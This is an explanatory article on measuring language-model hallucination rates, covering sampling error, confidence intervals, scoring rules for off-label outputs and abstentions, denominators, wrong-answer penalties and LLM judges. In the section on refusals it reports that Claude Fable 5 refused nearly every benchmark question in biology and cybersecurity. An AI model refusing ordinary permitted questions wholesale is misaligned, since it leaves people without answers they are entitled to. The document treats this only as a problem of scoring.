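# Estimating hallucination rates from small test sets: scoring rules, error ranges and sample sizes

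## What a small test set can tell us about an error rate

A language model hallucinates when it asserts something false or something its source material does not support. Its hallucination rate is the share of its outputs in which that happens. Evaluators cannot check every output, so they take a sample, often a few hundred outputs and sometimes a few dozen, and label each one as hallucinated or sound. The share labeled as hallucinated is their estimate of the model's overall rate. Standard statistics explains most of what such a small sample can tell us, though language models add some complications.

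### Items, outputs and rates

A test item is one question or problem in an evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines it in almost the same way. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. An output is what the model returns each time it is given an item. An evaluator who runs 20 items five times each has 100 outputs, but they usually carry less information than outputs on 100 different items would.

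A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of things that could have been one, and a reader needs to know what was counted in each. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing four of the company's models, shows that two models can change places depending on what is counted. The model o3 did very slightly better than GPT-4o on individual claims, with 12.7% incorrect against 12.9%. But it did worse on whole responses, 22.0% of which contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% for GPT-4o. Length probably explains part of this, because o3 made 7.7 correct claims per response to GPT-4o's 6.8, and every further claim is another chance to get something wrong.

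A test set is useful only for what it tells us about questions outside it. Suppose a law firm wants to know how often a model invents case citations when its associates ask for them. The target population is all of those requests, including next year's, and the test set is whichever 100 somebody pulled from the logs. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) formalizes this by treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions.

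Some people who report a score mean it to describe only the questions in the test set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this benchmark accuracy, and uses "generalized accuracy" for performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The error range is wider for generalized accuracy because it has to allow for chance in which questions were included. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions while it is still unclear which would do better on the rest.

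Some test sets deliberately differ from the target population. OpenAI built safety tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test is good for comparing models but useless for estimating how often users encounter a failure, however many conversations it contains.

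### Why test sets are small

The usual reason for a small test set is the price of labels. Someone who knows the subject has to read each output and decide whether it is true, and experts in law, medicine or mathematics are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract.

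Their other examples are even smaller, either overall or when divided up. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions. LiveBench averaged 55 examples per task. FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, so a rate for one branch of mathematics may be based on two problems.

Good practice reduces the sample further, because evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance should not report results on the items they used for tuning. As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests holding back 20 to 30% of the items for the final measurement. With a set of 300, the reported score would then be based on 60 to 90 items.

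### Sampling error

If a model's true hallucination rate is 8% and an evaluator tests it on 100 outputs drawn at random from the target population, the expected number of hallucinations is 8, but the evaluator will count exactly 8 only about 15% of the time. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible count when every output has the same independent chance of being a hallucination. Under this distribution, the count falls between 3 and 14 in 97.5% of such tests. In about one test in eleven, the evaluator finds 4 or fewer hallucinations and would report half the true rate or less. In about one in ten, the evaluator finds 12 or more.

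This gap between the rate in the test set and the rate in the target population is called sampling error when it comes purely from chance. If two evaluators each tested this same model on their own 100 outputs, sampling error alone would make their counts differ by four or more over a third of the time. Someone who thought the results came from two different models might conclude that one was better.

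The standard error measures how large the luck typically is. Score each output 1 if it is a hallucination and 0 if it is sound. With a true rate p, the variance of a single score is p(1 − p), the average of n independent scores has that variance divided by n, and the square root brings the result back to the scale of the rate:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed rate instead. For the 8% model and 100 outputs, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. Because of the square root in the formula, halving the standard error takes four times as many outputs. With 400 outputs it falls to 1.4 points, and with 10,000 it falls to 0.27. Miller shows the same effect with invented scores for two models, where the standard error is 0.7 points on a test of 5,000 questions and about 3 points on a test of 164. The formula does not include the size of the target population.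 As long as the population is much larger than the sample, 100 random outputs are as informative about a billion requests as about a million.

Miller points out that a measured error rate depends by chance both on which questions entered the test and on how the model answered them, since it may answer differently the next time. Running every question repeatedly and averaging the results reduces the variation from the answers, but only adding more questions reduces the variation from the choice of questions.

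### Confidence intervals and coverage

People usually want a range of rates that fit the data. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method meant to capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The percentage the method actually achieves is called its coverage, and it can be lower than 95%. Bowyer and colleagues checked several methods on simulated data, where they knew the true rate, and found that the most common textbook interval contains the true rate less often than it should when samples are small.

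The Wilson method, a formula for proportions that works well with small counts, gives an interval from 3.4% to 13.7% for 7 hallucinations in 100 outputs and from 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 in 100. Only the first interval contains the 8% model's true rate. The Wilson interval contains 8% whenever the count is from 3 to 13, which happens in 96% of tests, so the coverage in this case is 96%.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method before anyone has seen the data, not the probability that the true rate lies inside a particular interval. In the example, the true rate is 8%, which the interval from 0.6% to 7.0% does not contain. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage is a property of a long sequence of intervals and not of any single one. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*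 calls applying the 95% to a single interval the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and partly blames the name, suggesting that "coverage procedure" would have been more accurate. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found misunderstandings of these intervals in every population researchers had investigated, including people with long experience and substantial education.

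The misreading often does little harm, but it does matter when there is other evidence. If ten earlier tests of the same model all came out near 8%, a new result of 2 in 100 is more likely to be luck than a sign that the rate is below 7%, and the interval does not take the earlier tests into account. Stating the probability that the rate lies in a given range requires a Bayesian credible interval, which combines the data with a prior, an explicit assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand.

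Many published evaluations give no error range. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Hallucination rates often appear next to three other rates, which evaluators use when the model's job is to sort things into two classes. Take a model that must label emails "Spam" or "Not Spam", and suppose that it produces these results on 100 emails:

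| | Truly spam | Truly not spam |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "Spam" | 16 (true positives, TP) | 8 (false positives, FP) |
| Model answers "Not Spam" | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 72 (true negatives, TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of emails labelled "Spam" that are spam, and recall is the share of spam emails that the model labelled "Spam".

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 88/100 = 88%
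- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 16/24 = 67%
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 16/20 = 80%

Whether recall or precision matters depends on the use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates would look at recall, while one who wants to filter out the underqualified would look at precision.

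Accuracy, recall and precision have different denominators, so their sampling errors differ too. Accuracy here is computed from all 100 emails and has a standard error of about 3 points. Recall is computed from the 20 that were spam, and its standard error is about 9 points. Precision is computed from 24 emails, and its standard error is slightly larger than recall's. A test set of 100 items, which may sound tolerable, can include very few that count towards the figure a reader cares about.

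### Three causes of doubt about a reported rate

The table of emails has no cell for a model that answers "Promotional" or declines to answer. The scoring convention is the rule for whether to count such outputs as errors, exclude them from the denominator, or treat them some other way. It is one source of doubt about a reported rate. The other two are mistakes in the true labels in the table's columns and sampling error.

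Whether hallucinations are measured per package mentioned or per response can change how models rank. In an unusually large study, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) had five models each write about 40,000 pieces of code and counted references to software packages that do not exist. For the same responses, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest hallucination rate of the five as a share of all packages mentioned (5.02%) and the lowest as a share of all responses (2.15%). It had declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Those responses mention no packages, so they don't affect the rate per mention, but they lower the rate per response by adding to its denominator.

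Labeling errors also affected the measured rates. In earlier versions of the paper, Churilov had checked package names against lists from 2025, which missed newer packages, and had counted some correct import statements as hallucinations because a package's import name can differ from its install name. Checking against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate per mention fell by about one percentage point, from 4.62% to 3.63%. The standard error of that rate is only about a tenth of a point if mentions are treated as independent, so a correctly computed error bar on the original figure would have been well above the corrected rate.

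Bad labels are common in smaller sets as well. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe how benchmark labels, including wrong ones, stay fixed after release and pass into later benchmarks. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an automated audit of 1,047 medical calculation problems that flagged 279 of the reference answers (26.6%) as likely wrong. Some of the flagged questions had no valid answer, so a model that sensibly abstained would have received no credit. The 26.6% figure should be treated with some caution because a language model did the flagging. Human reviewers agreed with it in all seven reviews, but an auditor that is right only 75% of the time would also get seven out of seven about 13% of the time.

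A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't change the scoring convention or correct label errors. If the person labelling outputs from the earlier model, with its true rate of 8%, misses one hallucination in ten and wrongly flags one sound output in twenty, the expected measured rate is 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.05, or 11.8%. With 100 outputs, the interval would usually be wide enough to contain 8%. With 100,000, it would run from about 11.6% to 12.0%, which excludes the true rate.

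## How the counting rule changes accuracy, precision, recall and the hallucination rate

A language model that has to label emails "Spam" or "Not Spam" sometimes writes something else. Thoughtworks' *LLM benchmarks, evals and tests*, a guide from the software consultancy, gives "Promotional", "Unsubscribe Offer" and "Questionable" as examples. These are off-label outputs, meaning outputs outside the set of answers the task allows. The guide then imagines a model that has sorted 100 emails with these results:

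| | Truly spam (45) | Truly not spam (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "Spam" | 40 | 10 |
| Model answers "Not Spam" | 2 | 40 |
| Model answers something else | 3 | 5 |

Thoughtworks calls the eight off-label outputs hallucinations, which is a loose use of the word. "Promotional" may describe an email accurately, in which case the model's only error was not following its instructions. The term better fits the 12 emails put in the wrong class, because their labels are false. The hallucination rate is therefore 8% if only off-label outputs count, 12% if only wrong labels count, and 20% if both count.

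### Six ways to count eight emails

Accuracy, precision and recall also depend on what the evaluator does with those eight outputs:

| Rule for off-label outputs | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as the wrong class | 80/100 = 80% | 40/55 = 72.7% | 40/45 = 88.9% |
| Drop them | 80/92 = 87.0% | 40/50 = 80% | 40/42 = 95.2% |
| Keep them as a third predicted class | 80/100 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% | 40/45 = 88.9% |
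| Map them to "Spam" | 83/100 = 83% | 43/58 = 74.1% | 43/45 = 95.6% |
| Map them to "Not Spam" | 85/100 = 85% | 40/50 = 80% | 40/45 = 88.9% |
| Resolve each one correctly | 88/100 = 88% | 43/53 = 81.1% | 43/45 = 95.6% |

If the evaluator counts the eight answers that fit neither class as the wrong class, the three on spam become false negatives and the five on legitimate emails become false positives. Precision falls most, because its denominator then includes five emails that the model never called spam. If the evaluator keeps a third class instead, those five emails stay out of the denominator and precision is 80%. Recall is still lower, because the model did not catch the three spam emails in the third class.

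Thoughtworks applies two of these rules, either counting the outputs as the wrong class or dropping them, and gets ranges of 80 to 86.96% for accuracy, 72.7 to 80% for precision and 88.9 to 95.24% for recall. The upper end of each range is lower than the actual best case.

Dropping an output seems as generous as a rule can be, since it forgives the model completely. But it also takes away the chance that the output would have counted as right. The resulting accuracy of 87% is what the model would get on all 100 emails if it did exactly as well on the eight as on the other 92. A truly generous rule counts all eight as right, which gives 88%. In general, if a model gives n valid outputs, r of them right, and m off-label ones, then

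r / (n + m) ≤ r / n ≤ (r + m) / (n + m)

The left side is the worst-case accuracy, the middle is the accuracy after dropping, and the right side is the best-case accuracy. The true bounds for the spam filter are therefore 80 to 88% for accuracy, 72.7 to 81.1% for precision and 88.9 to 95.6% for recall.

The correction is small here, about one percentage point at most, because the model rarely outputs anything other than the two labels and is usually right when it uses one of them. The gap between the worst and best accuracy is m / (n + m), the share of outputs that are off-label. If 30 outputs in 100 were off-label and the model got 56 of the other 70 right, dropping the off-label outputs would give an accuracy of 80%, while the worst and best accuracy would be 56% and 86%.

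The dropped emails may also be harder for the model than the rest, since an output like "Questionable" suggests that the email was hard to classify. If off-label outputs cluster on hard emails, dropping those emails makes the test easier, by a different amount for each model.

The counting rule can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model always returns a valid label and gets 84 of the same 100 emails right. Its accuracy is four points higher than the first model's if off-label outputs count as errors, but three points lower if the evaluator drops them.

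### Matching the rule to the use

The right rule depends on what happens to an off-label output once the model is in use. Suppose the email program moves a message to the junk folder if the output is exactly "Spam" and delivers everything else. "Promotional" then has the same effect as "Not Spam", and the program reports no error. Counting off-label outputs as "Not Spam" describes this program correctly, with an accuracy of 85% and five of the 45 spam emails in the inbox. A more cautious program might quarantine every message the model doesn't label "Not Spam". Counting off-label outputs as "Spam" describes that program, which catches 43 of the spam emails but also holds back 15 legitimate ones, only ten of which the model labelled "Spam".

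If a person reviews the off-label cases, it makes sense to drop them, because the 87% is then the accuracy of the model's own decisions. The evaluator should also report that 8% of cases went to the reviewer. Otherwise, a model that gave valid labels to ten easy emails and left the other 90 to the reviewer could appear 100% accurate. Counting every off-label case as correct gives 88%, which is the accuracy of the model and reviewer together, provided the reviewer never makes a mistake.

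Counting off-label outputs as a third class suits software that stops with an error message, because an email without a decision is neither caught as spam nor wrongly flagged. Counting them as the wrong class doesn't match any simple program, because the software would have to deliver the three spam emails and junk the five legitimate ones. That rule is useful for calculating a worst case, but it is a misleading description of how software would behave.

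A developer can decide separately how to count each off-label phrase, as long as the decision doesn't depend on which emails turned out to be spam. For example, "Unsubscribe Offer" leans towards spam, while "Questionable" is close to declining to answer.

Refusals pose the same problem, and some current models refuse often enough for it to matter a good deal. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how two testing companies handled this. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, which covered roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

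Including answers from the older model, Opus 4.8, is appropriate for customers whose refused requests are sent to that model, and counting refusals as failures is appropriate for those who use Fable 5 alone. Neither rule measures much of what Fable 5 knows about biology or cybersecurity, where Vals AI reported that it refused nearly every question. In those subjects, the first rule mostly measures Opus 4.8, and the second would give a score close to zero however much Fable 5 knew.

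### What to divide the wrong answers by

An abstention is an output in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. There are three common ways to calculate a hallucination rate, and they differ in whether the denominator includes abstentions. Evaluators can divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions (the rate per question), questions the model attempted (the rate per attempt), or questions it did not answer correctly (the rate per miss). Misses include wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions.

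Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose the rate per miss. Their test measures how well models recall facts without search or other tools, and the prompt tells each model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades every output as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the counts are c, p, i and a in that order, the test's three figures are

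- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12% per question, 13% per attempt (12 out of 91, ignoring partial answers) and 57% per miss (12 out of the 21 it didn't answer correctly). Because Artificial Analysis rounds accuracy and net score to whole numbers, the rate per miss could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

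We can check this arithmetic against results for two earlier models on an older set of questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a rate per miss of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 missed 32.8% of the questions, so its share of wrong answers was 72.6% of 32.8%, or 23.8%. The same calculation gives 22.0% for Fable 5. Subtracting the share of wrong answers from the accuracy gives both models a net score of 43.4, which is consistent with Artificial Analysis's report that their net scores were level.

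Fable 5.1 was therefore wrong on an additional 1.8% of the questions compared with Fable 5, but its rate per miss was nine points higher. About five of those points come from the extra wrong answers. The other four come from its extra right answers, which left fewer misses to divide by.

The gap between two models can change a great deal with the denominator. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. OpenAI treats the rate per question as the hallucination rate, but the same results also give the other two:

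| Hallucination rate | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per question | 26% | 75% | 49 points |
| Per attempt | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% | 22 points |
| Per miss | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% | 65 points |

The difference between these models looks smaller in the rate per attempt than in the rate per miss, so someone could play it down or stress it by choosing which rate to quote. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead.

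### The case for each denominator

The rate per question is the right one for estimating how much false information a model will produce. If people asked 10,000 questions like those in SimpleQA, they would get about 2,600 false answers from gpt-5-thinking-mini and 7,500 from o4-mini. The estimate holds only if the real questions are about as hard as the test questions. Adding easy questions to the test lowers the rate without changing the model.

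The rate per attempt matters to a user who already has an answer, because it gives the chance that the answer is false. Unlike the other two rates, it can't be improved by abstaining at random. If o4-mini declined a random half of its questions, its rate per question would drop from 75% to about 38% and its rate per miss from 99% to about 43%, but its rate per attempt would stay at 76%. To lower it by abstaining, a model has to decline the questions it would have got wrong. The rate per attempt ignores how often a model declines, however, so a model that answered only one question in a hundred, and answered it correctly, would have a perfect rate of 0%.

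The rate per miss measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right answer, so questions it gets right don't affect it. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 30 wrong ones and abstains 20 times. If we add 100 easy questions and it gets them all right, its rate per question halves from 30% to 15% and its rate per attempt falls from 37.5% to about 17%, but its rate per miss remains 60%. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated AA-Omniscience in October, it removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell for that reason alone. Removing a question that a model had answered correctly doesn't change its rate per miss.

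The rate per miss can badly mislead someone who takes it for the chance of a false answer. A model that never abstains and gives no partial answers has a rate of 100%, even if it gets 99 questions right and one wrong, because its only miss is a wrong answer. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model with 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline. It now has 70 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. It gives no more wrong answers than before, but its rate per miss has risen from 40% to 67%.

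In results from 2025, the choice of rate changes which of two models looks better. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 16% and a rate per miss of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, against 39% and 64% for Grok 4. From these figures, Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and Grok 4 about 39%. Leaving out partial answers, however, roughly 58% of Haiku's attempts were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it attempted far fewer questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit systems with search tools, where it can look up an answer it lacks. A user with no way to look things up could more safely rely on an answer from Grok 4.

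Evaluators should publish accuracy next to the hallucination rate, whichever denominator they choose, because a model can avoid false answers by not answering. On the December board, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate per miss, at 8%. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on that board, at about 57%.

### Partial answers

Some answers are only partially correct. One question in AA-Omniscience asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues grade "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A partially correct answer doesn't raise accuracy and isn't penalized in the net score. It still counts as a miss, so it increases the denominator of the hallucination rate and lowers the rate.

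The treatment of partial answers changes Fable 5.1's hallucination rate per miss by several percentage points. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% right and 23.8% wrong, so about 2.4% must have been partial answers. The convention in use gives a rate of 72.6%, the lowest of the options. Counting partial answers as wrong would raise it to 80%. Counting them as correct or dropping them would also raise it, to 78%, because there would be fewer misses.

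Evaluators also need a rule for separating answers from abstentions. In one example that Jackson and colleagues give their grading model, the question is who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy. The sample output includes a disclaimer that the model is not aware of the answer, then names Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. The correct answer is Ginet, and the grade is "not attempted". That grade seems fair, but it also means that wrong guesses carry no penalty if they follow such a disclaimer. An evaluator who thinks users will act on these guesses might reasonably count them as attempts.

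### Penalties for wrong answers

If only right answers earn points, a model should always guess. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it names a date and no chance if it abstains. OpenAI argues that the main tests in the field should penalize confident errors more than abstentions, because developers train models to do well on those tests.

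The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t. A model with probability q of being right can expect q − t(1 − q) points from answering, which is more than zero when

q > t / (1 + t)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, which the AA-Omniscience net score uses, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, which might suit questions about drug doses.

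Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that under their scoring rule, a model that abstained from every question would score 0, enough to rank fourth of the 36 models they had tried when they published the test. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25, compared with 0 for one that answered nothing.

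The exact penalty for a wrong answer hardly matters in some comparisons but decides others. On the SimpleQA figures, o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini only if the penalty is less than about 0.04 points, and almost nobody thinks false answers are that harmless. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8% more right answers and 1.8% more wrong ones than Fable 5, so it scores higher if the penalty is below 1 point and lower if it is above 1. Anthropic describes a similar trade in another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more right and wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

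Weighting the figures differently amounts to choosing another penalty for wrong answers. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to the share of missed questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). With those weights, the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would lower the index by about a quarter of a point, even though it left the net score unchanged.

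### Fixing the rule and reporting the bounds

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by writing down the rule before they see any outputs. The rule should cover which strings count as valid answers (for example, whether "This looks like spam." counts as "Spam"), how to treat off-label outputs, refusals, empty responses, partial answers and hedged guesses, and what the denominator is. An evaluator who decides afterwards can report the spam filter's accuracy as either 80% or 87%, whichever they prefer, and both figures will be arithmetically correct. No rule will cover everything a language model might write. When a new kind of output appears, the evaluator can add a rule for it, state that the addition came later, and report the result with and without it.

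They should also publish the raw counts. With the six numbers in the table of emails, a reader can apply any of the rules, but a reader who has only the 87% cannot calculate the 80%. Even accuracy and net score together only narrow Fable 5.2's rate per miss to between 51% and 63%, whereas four raw counts would give the exact rate.

Where cases remain ambiguous, evaluators should compute the metric twice, once with all of them decided against the model and once with all of them decided in its favor. They need to recalculate the whole fraction each time, because an ambiguous case can change the denominator as well as the numerator. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, abstains on 20, and on the last 10 says it isn't sure but offers a wrong guess. If the guesses count as abstentions, its hallucination rate is 10% per question, 14% per attempt and 25% per miss.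 If they count as wrong answers, the three rates are 20%, 25% and 50%.

These bounds also show whether a comparison depends on the rule. One model is better than another on a given test under every rule only if its worst case beats the other's best case. The spam filter, with an accuracy of 80 to 88%, could be better or worse than a rival with 84%, depending on the rule. The gap between the bounds closes only when someone decides what the email program should do with "Promotional". Testing more emails wouldn't narrow it, because if 8% of the outputs were off-label, the gap would still be eight points with 10,000 emails.

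## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Before an evaluator can count hallucinations, someone has to decide which outputs qualify. The word covers both unsupported and false statements, but an unsupported statement can be true, so the same answer can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other.

### Unsupported answers and false answers

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both meanings formally for questions that come with a short reference answer. Let R be the reference answer and c a claim in the model's answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. The answer is a hallucination

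- by the faithfulness criterion, if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c
- by the factual-correctness criterion, if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any claim that is specific enough to check and is false

The first condition is easier to meet, because a reference can fail to support a claim simply by not mentioning it. One question in their study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". Four possible answers show where the criteria agree:

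| Answer | Hallucination by faithfulness? | Hallucination by factual correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne." | No | No |
| "Melbourne, the capital of New South Wales." | Yes | Yes |
| "Sydney." | Yes | Yes |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria." | Yes | No |

The last answer is a shortened version of what one model wrote. Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, but the one-word reference doesn't mention this. The second answer names the right city but is a hallucination by both criteria because it includes a false detail.

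The definitions give odd results when the reference is wrong. A model that repeats the error is faithful but factually incorrect, while a true answer counts as a hallucination by both criteria because it contradicts the reference.

Faithfulness is usually the right criterion when a model summarizes a document or answers from supplied sources. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract doesn't want terms from other contracts, even if those terms are real. Factual correctness suits open questions, where the reference is only a short note of the expected answer.

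Even for summaries, evaluators have to decide how much outside knowledge a model may use. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe an article which reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963. A summary says he won the Masters Tournament, but the article doesn't explain that the winner gets a green jacket. Ding and colleagues put sentences like this, which follow from the document only with outside knowledge, in a separate category. About 9% of sentences fell into it, averaged over the models they tested, while about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. A model with both figures would have a hallucination rate of 6% or 15%, depending on whether the evaluator allows outside knowledge.

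### How far the criterion moves the rate

To measure the effect of the criterion, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models answered every question, giving 900 question-answer pairs. One person labeled all 900 for factual correctness, checking the reference first and then sources such as Wikipedia if the reference didn't settle a claim.

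By these labels, 38.0% of Gemma-2-9B's answers were hallucinations, as were 44.7% of Llama-3-8B's and 51.0% of Mistral-7B's. The rate was 72.3% on HotpotQA and about 30% on each of the other two sets. Valjakka and colleagues built the collection to compare labeling methods and don't offer these figures as estimates of how often the models hallucinate in general.

They then gave the same 900 answers to seven LLM judges, which are language models that label other models' outputs in place of a person. One prompt told the judge to flag any claim that the reference did not support. Another asked for factual correctness and explained that a detail missing from the reference is not thereby contradicted. The person's overall rate was 44.6%. The judges' rates, pooled over the three answering models, were:

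| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.9% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 44.1% |

With the faithfulness prompt, every judge flagged more hallucinations than the person did. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, compared with the person's 153. Its flags mostly followed the prompt, so the extra ones are errors only if the evaluator wanted to measure factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7, the other leading model among the judges, came close to the person's rate with either prompt, so strong judges can evidently apply the same instruction very differently.

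The factual-correctness prompt brought most judges much closer to the person's rate, but it made Llama-3-8B far too lenient. Its rates were 12.7% for Mistral-7B, 20.7% for itself and 22.3% for Gemma-2-9B, which reverses the person's ranking.

The second prompt also included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues tested each criterion in both a short and a structured version with GPT-5-mini. Switching the criterion in the short version changed the label on 29.6% of the answers. Adding structure to the factual-correctness prompt changed only 4.3%.

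They also tested directly whether true additions were causing the extra flags. They took 140 answers that two people had both labeled as sound and had another model cut each one down to its core answer. They discarded two faulty extractions, and the remaining answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the 138 full answers and 32 of the shortened ones. Additions therefore explain more than half of these false alarms, but something else must explain the rest.

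A judge can get the hallucination rate nearly right and still mislabel many answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini's rate was within one point of the person's, but it wrongly flagged 58 answers and missed 66 hallucinations. Those errors nearly cancelled because hallucinations were common in this set. In a set with few hallucinations, the judge would have fewer to miss and more sound answers to flag wrongly, so its rate would probably be too high unless the evaluator corrected for its errors statistically.

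### Claims, responses and conversations

The unit of counting can be a claim, a sentence, a whole response or a conversation. Suppose a model writes responses of 10 claims each, and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false. The share of responses with at least one false claim is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

If each of a model's claims has an independent 2% chance of being false, a response with ten claims has about an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim. For a conversation with five such responses, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An evaluator could truthfully report a hallucination rate of 2%, 18% or 64% for this model, depending on whether they count claims, responses or conversations.

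Claims in the same response are not independent. A model that gets a person's birth year wrong will probably get their age wrong too, and a response on an obscure subject is likely to contain more errors than one on a familiar subject. If each response contains ten claims and 2% of all claims are false, the share of responses with at least one false claim can be anywhere from 2%, when every response is either entirely false or entirely true, to 20%, when no response contains more than one false claim.

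OpenAI's chart of four models suggests that errors cluster. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and responses averaged about 7.5 claims. If errors were independent and all responses had that length, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error. The chart gives 4.8%. Part of the gap must come from the definition, because the response figure includes only major incorrect claims, while the claim figure also includes minor ones. OpenAI's response-level rate for GPT-6 Astra includes any error, so it is not comparable with the response-level rate in the chart.

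The size of an improvement also depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The prompts came from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, so many responses may have contained several. Correcting one of three errors lowers the share of false claims, but the response still contains an error. The gap could also arise if GPT-5.4 wrote longer responses, because each would contain more claims that could be false.

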